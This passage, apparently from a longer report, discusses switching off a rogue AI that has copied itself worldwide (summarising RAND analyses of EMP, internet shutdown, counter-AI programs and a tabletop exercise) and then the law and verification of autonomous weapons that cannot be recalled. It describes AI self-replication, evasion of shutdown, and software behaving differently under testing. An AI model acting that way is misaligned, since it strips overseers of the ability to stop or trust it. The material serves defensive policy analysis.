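People might also hesitate to use the switch. If the AI that was misdirecting some drones was also shooting down incoming missiles, turning it off during an attack could lead to more deaths than leaving it on. A country could reduce this risk by keeping a simpler defence system in reserve, with crews who still knew how to operate it.

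### An AI that spreads to other computers

If a central AI has copied itself to computers around the world, its owner can turn off the original but not the copies on other people's machines.

Software can copy itself without a factory, but it needs suitable computers. The largest models require expensive chips that most homes and offices don't have, so copies would be concentrated in data centres. The data centres' owners could shut the copies down if they knew which machines were running them, but any copy they missed could produce more.

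*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines how the United States might stop an AI that had already spread worldwide. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, looked only at methods that one country could use quickly and with global effect. He considered three and found none of them reliable.

The most destructive method would be to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics on the ground. Vermeer roughly estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to produce a strong enough pulse over a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and damage to electricity supplies could severely hamper people's efforts to respond. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

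Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and work together. But the internet has no central switch, and it has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, active or planned. Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet.

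The remaining option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue AI's copies need or to find and delete those copies. Vermeer considers this more likely to work than the others, partly because people could run their programs in whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computers. But these programs don't exist yet, and they could also escape control.

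These findings apply to an extreme case. Vermeer assumes that the AI can survive without human maintenance, so it would have to keep power stations and computers running itself. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, because they don't have global reach. Where people can identify specific targets, he thinks such measures would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. His analysis therefore supports stopping an AI before it spreads, while cutting its power would still work.

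Before people could switch off a central AI, they would need to know that they were dealing with one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US government officials. In the scenario, they played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They learned only in the second half that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. By then, the agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

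The participants wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if they thought China was behind the attack, but wanted China's help in closing down networks if they thought a rogue AI was. They couldn't do both, so the AI could spread while they identified the attacker.

In all four exercises, participants doubted that the United States could carry out a widespread shutdown of computer-controlled machines. They wanted to know which machines were most dangerous and whether anybody could turn those off separately. Smith and colleagues suggest that this might require shutdown switches and manual backups in the machines, and arrangements with the companies that own them. The exercises show that experienced officials could not name a way to shut the machines down, but they can't show whether a shutdown would work, because RAND wrote the scenario and decided how far the AI had spread.

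Another RAND paper, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, is more hopeful. It argues that people can design practical safeguards to protect infrastructure from attacks by a superintelligence. These would help even if nobody could find a way to switch off the AI, just as good air defences help against drones that nobody can recall.

### An AI that launches independent weapons

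A central AI could launch independent weapons, so the two are not always alternatives. Suppose it launches 100 independent drones a minute, each with a half-hour battery. People take ten minutes to notice and decide to intervene, then 35 seconds to shut the AI down. By then, about 1,058 drones have taken off. Shutting down the AI prevents further launches but does not stop those drones, and the last of them may fly for another half hour. If people had decided after two minutes, about 258 drones would have taken off.

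An AI could obey its own off switch and still leave people with a thousand weapons that cannot be switched off. Soares and colleagues' requirement that an AI build only machines that obey shutdown commands would prevent this. A similar requirement for launching weapons would limit the AI to weapons that accept a stop order. A weaker rule would require a person to approve each launch of an independent weapon, since the weapon could not be stopped afterward.

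If the AI also ran the factories that made the drones, as in the RAND exercises, it could keep replacing those that crashed or ran out of power. Shutting it down would then matter much more, even though it would not recall the drones already in the air.

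## Human oversight when nobody can intervene after launch

If a person must approve every launch of a weapon that nobody can recall, that approval is the last human decision in the attack. Governments disagree about whether it counts as human control. This disagreement affects the argument's third premise, that limits set before launch do not replace recall. The laws of war might treat a careful launch as sufficient, or they might require that somebody be able to stop the weapon after launch.

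### The duty to cancel an attack

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war. Most countries have joined the treaty, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye have not. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible. They must not go ahead if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

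Once the attack is under way, paragraph 2(b) requires the attackers to cancel or suspend it if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The Red Cross treats a similar rule as customary law, which also binds countries outside the treaty, but that version only requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel.

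Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled when a mistake becomes apparent, but does not specify to whom. If a drone has no control link, its crew will not learn that a bus full of evacuees has broken down beside the target, so they never breach the duty by failing to cancel. Either the duty has no practical effect on such weapons, or an army may not set up its attacks in a way that prevents the duty from ever applying.

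### Is a careful launch enough?

On the permissive reading, a weapon that nobody can recall is lawful if its users took proper precautions before launch. Armies have long used such weapons, including artillery shells, and hardly anyone thinks that Article 57 bans artillery.

Several governments defended this view when the UN experts met on 1 September 2026, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Finland said that every weapon has "a point of no return". Singapore gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a person would have no time to intervene meaningfully. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement when they design and configure a weapon, plan its mission and decide to activate it, without supervising every stage.

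Finland added that software on board can abort an attack when people no longer can. This is an advantage over a shell, because a drone could break off if it recognised an ambulance. But if the software had misidentified a bus as an armoured vehicle, nothing would trigger an abort.

On the stricter reading, precautions taken before launch are not enough when a weapon flies for a long time and searches a wide area. Norway accepted that a decision made before activation can be enough in some cases but not all. It relied on another part of Article 57, the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and said this duty requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

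Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore and Finland feared that this would mean constant human control. Norway replied that it meant only that somebody must be able to apply the result to the weapon whenever the law requires a judgement.

Pakistan distinguished a commander's care from the commander's control over the weapon. A commander who studies the target area and makes an honest forecast may still have no power over what the weapon does next. Pakistan objected to wording under which a diligent commander would meet the requirement "whatever the system was capable of doing".

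The ICRC took a position between the two readings. It told the meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects.

This seems the most convincing reading of the three. It explains why shells are lawful, since a gunner can predict fairly well where and when one will land, and it doesn't require a receiver in every weapon. But under this reading a launch is lawful only if the forecast is likely to hold until the strike, which depends on how long the weapon flies, where it searches and what it looks for.

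Article 57 also applies to the choice of weapon. Suppose a commander has two similar drones, and only one can be recalled after launch. If a recall would probably save civilians and jamming is unlikely, the commander should send that drone. Article 57 would then matter before launch, even if nobody could cancel the attack afterwards.

### Two minutes, six hours and a petrol station

Both readings allow a crew to fire a missile that needs two minutes to reach a fuel depot when they have just confirmed that no civilians are nearby. A receiver on the missile would rarely help, because in the earlier example of a mistaken launch, somebody needed two minutes just to notice the error.

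Suppose a loitering munition searches a valley for armoured vehicles for six hours, and civilian vehicles that its software would mistake for targets enter the valley at random times, once every 12 hours on average. The chance that at least one enters within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/12).

| Search | Chance that such a vehicle arrives |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.3% |
| 30 minutes | 4% |
| 6 hours | 39% |
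| 6 hours, over four times the area with similar traffic | 86% |

A crew who saw an empty valley at launch would have good grounds for a two-minute attack, but not for a six-hour search. A control link would help, though perhaps less than a shorter search. If an operator could recall the munition in time in half of these cases, the risk over six hours would fall from 39 to 22 per cent. A half-hour search with no link has a risk of 4 per cent, although it is also less likely to find a real target.

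The kind of target matters as much as the time. The ICRC distinguishes things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from those that are military only because of how somebody is using them. A tank that was a lawful target at noon will usually still be one at six o'clock, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers at noon may be carrying commuters by then, and a sensor that only recognises buses cannot detect the change.

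A six-hour search by a weapon that cannot be recalled can therefore be lawful if the weapon looks only for warships on an empty stretch of sea. The same search is very hard to justify in a valley where people live, and the stricter reading is right in that case.

The Zaporizhzhia strike, in which a Russian drone with no antenna for operator control killed three people at a petrol station, is a poor case for a duty to cancel, because a recall might have come too late. What the crew knew before launch matters more. A petrol station is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, for instance by supplying an army, and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. If this one served only civilians, the attack was unlawful before the drone took off, whether or not the crew could recall it.

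### Intent and responsibility

Some violations of the laws of war are not crimes. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires that the accused meant to cause a result or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that this leaves a gap, because the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim". On this view, a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills someone in a way the commander could not have foreseen while nobody is watching it.

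Other lawyers reply that the people who deploy a weapon remain responsible for what it does, and for the precautions they took or failed to take. Their argument is a good one in the Zaporizhzhia case. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime, no matter who dies. If the crew knew that the petrol station was purely civilian, they had the necessary intent when they programmed the drone, whichever propane tank the software later selected.

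The gap is more serious when people choose a lawful kind of target and the weapon finds something else. Suppose a commander knows that one launch in 100 ends in a mistaken attack on civilians. After a single launch, nobody could show that the commander knew it would end in such an attack. Over 1,000 launches, however, the commander knows almost for certain that some will kill civilians, but not which ones. It is unclear whether a court would judge the launches together or one at a time.

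Courts have not always required knowledge. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of General Stanislav Galić, that reckless attacks on civilians could count as wilful. If prosecutors could rely on that standard, a commander who sent a weapon on a six-hour search of a populated valley would face a much greater risk of conviction.

At the September meeting, Sri Lanka warned that if control became a purely technical matter, it would be exceptionally difficult to hold a commander responsible for a software failure. It also called "indirect" control a loophole, because armies could use it to pass off programming done before a mission as human control.

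A state's responsibility does not depend on anybody's intent. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do in a war, and may have to pay compensation. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS restates the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It would also have states investigate incidents and act on what they find. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the GGE's later report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons.

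### What the Pentagon requires

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define what level is appropriate, and a decision before launch may be enough.

The directive is more definite about time and area. Testing must show that a weapon completes its engagements within a period and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Without a receiver, it can't get that input, so it has to end the engagement by itself. A drone with a reliable timer and boundary could meet this requirement even though nobody could recall it.

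The directive's rule on lost communications applies only to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, meaning weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. If such a weapon loses contact, for example because an enemy jams a remotely piloted drone, it must not start choosing its own targets. The rule doesn't stop the Pentagon from approving a weapon that chooses its own targets from the start, with or without contact.

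The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. It also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. If that meant switching off a weapon in flight, it would rule out independent machines. But it could also mean that the weapon detects its own fault, or that the army grounds the rest of the fleet.

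These rules may soon be replaced. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese news report that relays a *Washington Post* investigation. By late September, around the end of that period, the government had not published a new version.

### What "and/or" permits

The UN experts' draft of December 2025 lists measures by which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. One is to limit what types of targets a weapon can attack on its own, for how long, over what area and how many times. Another is to prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission settings without human intervention. The draft gives no figures for these limits, such as a maximum number of hours or attacks.

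Under the clause on stopping a weapon, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a weapon with such a mechanism could satisfy the clause even if nobody can deactivate it in a timely manner.

| Can a person deactivate the weapon in time? | Does it have a self-destruct or similar mechanism? | Meets the clause with "and/or"? | Would it meet the clause with "and"? |
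|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |

The third row describes a weapon that nobody can recall. An army could launch 10,000 drones without receivers, each with a single warhead, a timer that disarms it after half an hour, and a two-kilometre boundary. The drones would meet the clause on stopping, and their duration, area and number of attacks would be limited. Even a flat battery might count as self-deactivation, as it can under the convention's protocol on mines. The draft sets no deadline for stopping and no maximum failure rate, unlike the rules for scattered anti-personnel mines.

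The second row is a problem for a different reason. A drone with a receiver and no timer would also pass, but jamming could leave its crew unable to stop it. Replacing "or" with "and" would have covered both cases, but it would have required a receiver in every small drone and every torpedo.

The "and/or" clause doesn't make every weapon without recall acceptable, because other parts of the draft limit how autonomous weapons can be used. The draft prohibits any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, which could rule out the six-hour search of a populated valley, whatever mechanism the munition carried. It also restricts the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. But the clause still treats self-deactivation as an alternative to human intervention, which contradicts the third premise.

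### From the July draft to the September report

By July 2026 the experts had a draft report, which set out the measures of control in paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises one of them as the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The draft no longer included the restriction to objects that are military by nature, and the ICRC considered this a serious loss.

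At the meeting on 1 September, delegates discussed a version in which the weapon "can be deactivated or neutralized in a timely manner". The wording no longer mentioned self-destruction as an alternative, but it did not specify who or what had to deactivate the weapon. Sri Lanka thought the clause called for real-time human control. China observed that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose contact, and proposed that designers include deactivation and self-destruction "as needed".

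The United States objected to the phrase "in a timely manner" because the laws of war set no general limit on how long a weapon may operate. Borrowing from the mine protocol, it proposed that states take measures, "to the extent feasible", to neutralise or deactivate a weapon that no longer served its military purpose. Under that wording, an army could argue that fitting a receiver or a timer to a cheap drone was not feasible.

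But the United States also suggested a separate measure that the December draft lacked, to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", again to the extent feasible. This comes closer to a duty of recall than the "and/or" clause did, because it concerns intervention in an attack and not just the weapon's eventual shutdown. The American delegation acknowledged that such intervention is at times not feasible.

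Delegates also disagreed about the cap on the number of attacks. The chair had suggested deleting it because the scale of an operation already covered it. Denmark welcomed the deletion, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the cap restored. Norway said a weapon could make a set number of attacks and then need new authorisation, which would keep its behaviour close to what its commander intended.

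The group adopted its final report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on the night of 4 September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also relays *Washington Post* reporting, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours behind closed doors revising the text on the last day. They removed a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

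Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists other losses, including ethical considerations and the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Neither list mentions the deactivation clause, so some version of it probably survived. The report still says that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and that people can exercise them directly or indirectly.

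For a weapon without a receiver, the loss of predictability and reliability may matter more than the wording on deactivation. If people can't intervene after launch, they can control the weapon only by forecasting what it will do, and they can trust that forecast only if the weapon behaves predictably. The prohibition on weapons with uncontrollable effects partly addresses this problem, but it doesn't require anyone to demonstrate reliability in advance.

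### What governments want

| | Is a decision before launch enough? | Should there be a new treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Only if users can anticipate and limit the effects | Yes, with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people |
| United States | Sometimes; later intervention only where feasible | Prefers voluntary rules |
| Russia | Each state should choose its own form of control | No |
| Türkiye | Sometimes; people need not keep constant direct control | No |
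| Ireland | Only if people can still act on their judgement | Yes |

The ICRC wants a treaty because it doubts that existing law is specific enough. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, for instance by killing wounded or surrendering soldiers.

Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. At a meeting to prepare for the November conference, it said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that such weapons could reduce the harm of war, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. Under that approach, a state could declare that loading a petrol station's coordinates was sufficient control, and other states would have no rule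 to cite against it.

According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye accepted the September report only on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations, does not require constant direct control and should not become the basis of a treaty.

In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including a majority of the convention's members (70 of 128). These states differ on how much human control a treaty should require. Sri Lanka wanted continuous oversight, while Ireland and Norway accepted indirect control, as long as people could act on their judgement when the law required it. A treaty on Ireland and Norway's terms might still allow a short-range drone with no receiver for commands.

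### The November conference

In October 2026 a group of seven states proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the United Nations. The vote did not bind the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva the following month and could act only by consensus.

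*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, most states supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the proposal was for an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

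The experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. At the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the big arms producers that opposed binding rules.

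The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to seek them elsewhere. Governments have done this before, agreeing the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside this convention, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. India, South Africa and South Korea have warned against splitting the discussion between forums, partly because a treaty without the major military powers would leave out many of the weapons it was meant to govern.

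Until at least the end of 2028, no treaty specific to autonomous weapons is likely to require a receiver, a timer or a limit on search time. Article 57 and the customary rules still apply, along with whatever each country requires of its own forces.

### Checking limits that exist only in software

Even a binding limit would be hard to enforce. A rule that a drone may search for no more than 20 minutes, for example, could be stored as a single number in its memory. Inspectors couldn't see that number from outside the drone, the way they can spot a missile silo in satellite images or count the launchers on a ship.

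| Limit | What an inspector could examine | How an army could change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Battery or fuel | The size of the battery or tank | By fitting a larger one |
| Ability to receive a recall | The receiver, and the drone's response to a test order | By removing the receiver or changing the software |
| Timer or boundary | The program and its settings | By entering new settings before launch |
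| Permitted targets | The program, and its behaviour in trials | By loading a new target library |

Governments are unlikely to let foreign inspectors read the programs. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the September report should require anyone to share source code or training data. The December draft relies on each state to review its own weapons and encourages only a voluntary exchange of practices, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets. The United States also favours voluntary exchanges.

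Inspectors could check a drone's program without reading it by calculating its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the program. If the program on a drone in a depot had the same hash as an approved model's, the drone would be running the approved software. But the hash wouldn't show what the software does, or the search area and time, which crews enter separately for each mission. A crew could enter a search time of 20 minutes on the day of the inspection and six hours the day after, and the hash would be the same.

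Inspectors would learn more about the drone's behaviour from trials. If 300 test flights all ended on time, they could be 95 per cent confident that the timer failed in no more than about 1 per cent of flights under the same conditions. That assumes the drone behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test, and an army at war has far more at stake than Volkswagen did.

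After an attack, investigators need a record of what the weapon detected and why it fired. A reusable drone can return with this record, but a one-way drone usually destroys it along with the target, and there is no copy if the drone transmitted nothing. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can verify what drones detected or attacked on jammed missions. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators learned as much as they did because some drones failed to explode and one computer's data was not encrypted. Russia could easily encrypt such data in future. A traceability requirement might have obliged states to keep these records, but the experts dropped it, along with other provisions, in September.

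Limits on hardware would be easier to check. A treaty could, for example, allow weapons without a receiver only if their batteries lasted less than half an hour. Inspectors could weigh the battery, and investigators could measure one from a wreck. This would work for small drones near the front but not for long-range drones, which may need several hours of fuel just to reach a distant target. A drone could use the same fuel to fly directly to a fixed location or to spend a long time searching for anything that looked like a target, and only its software would determine which.
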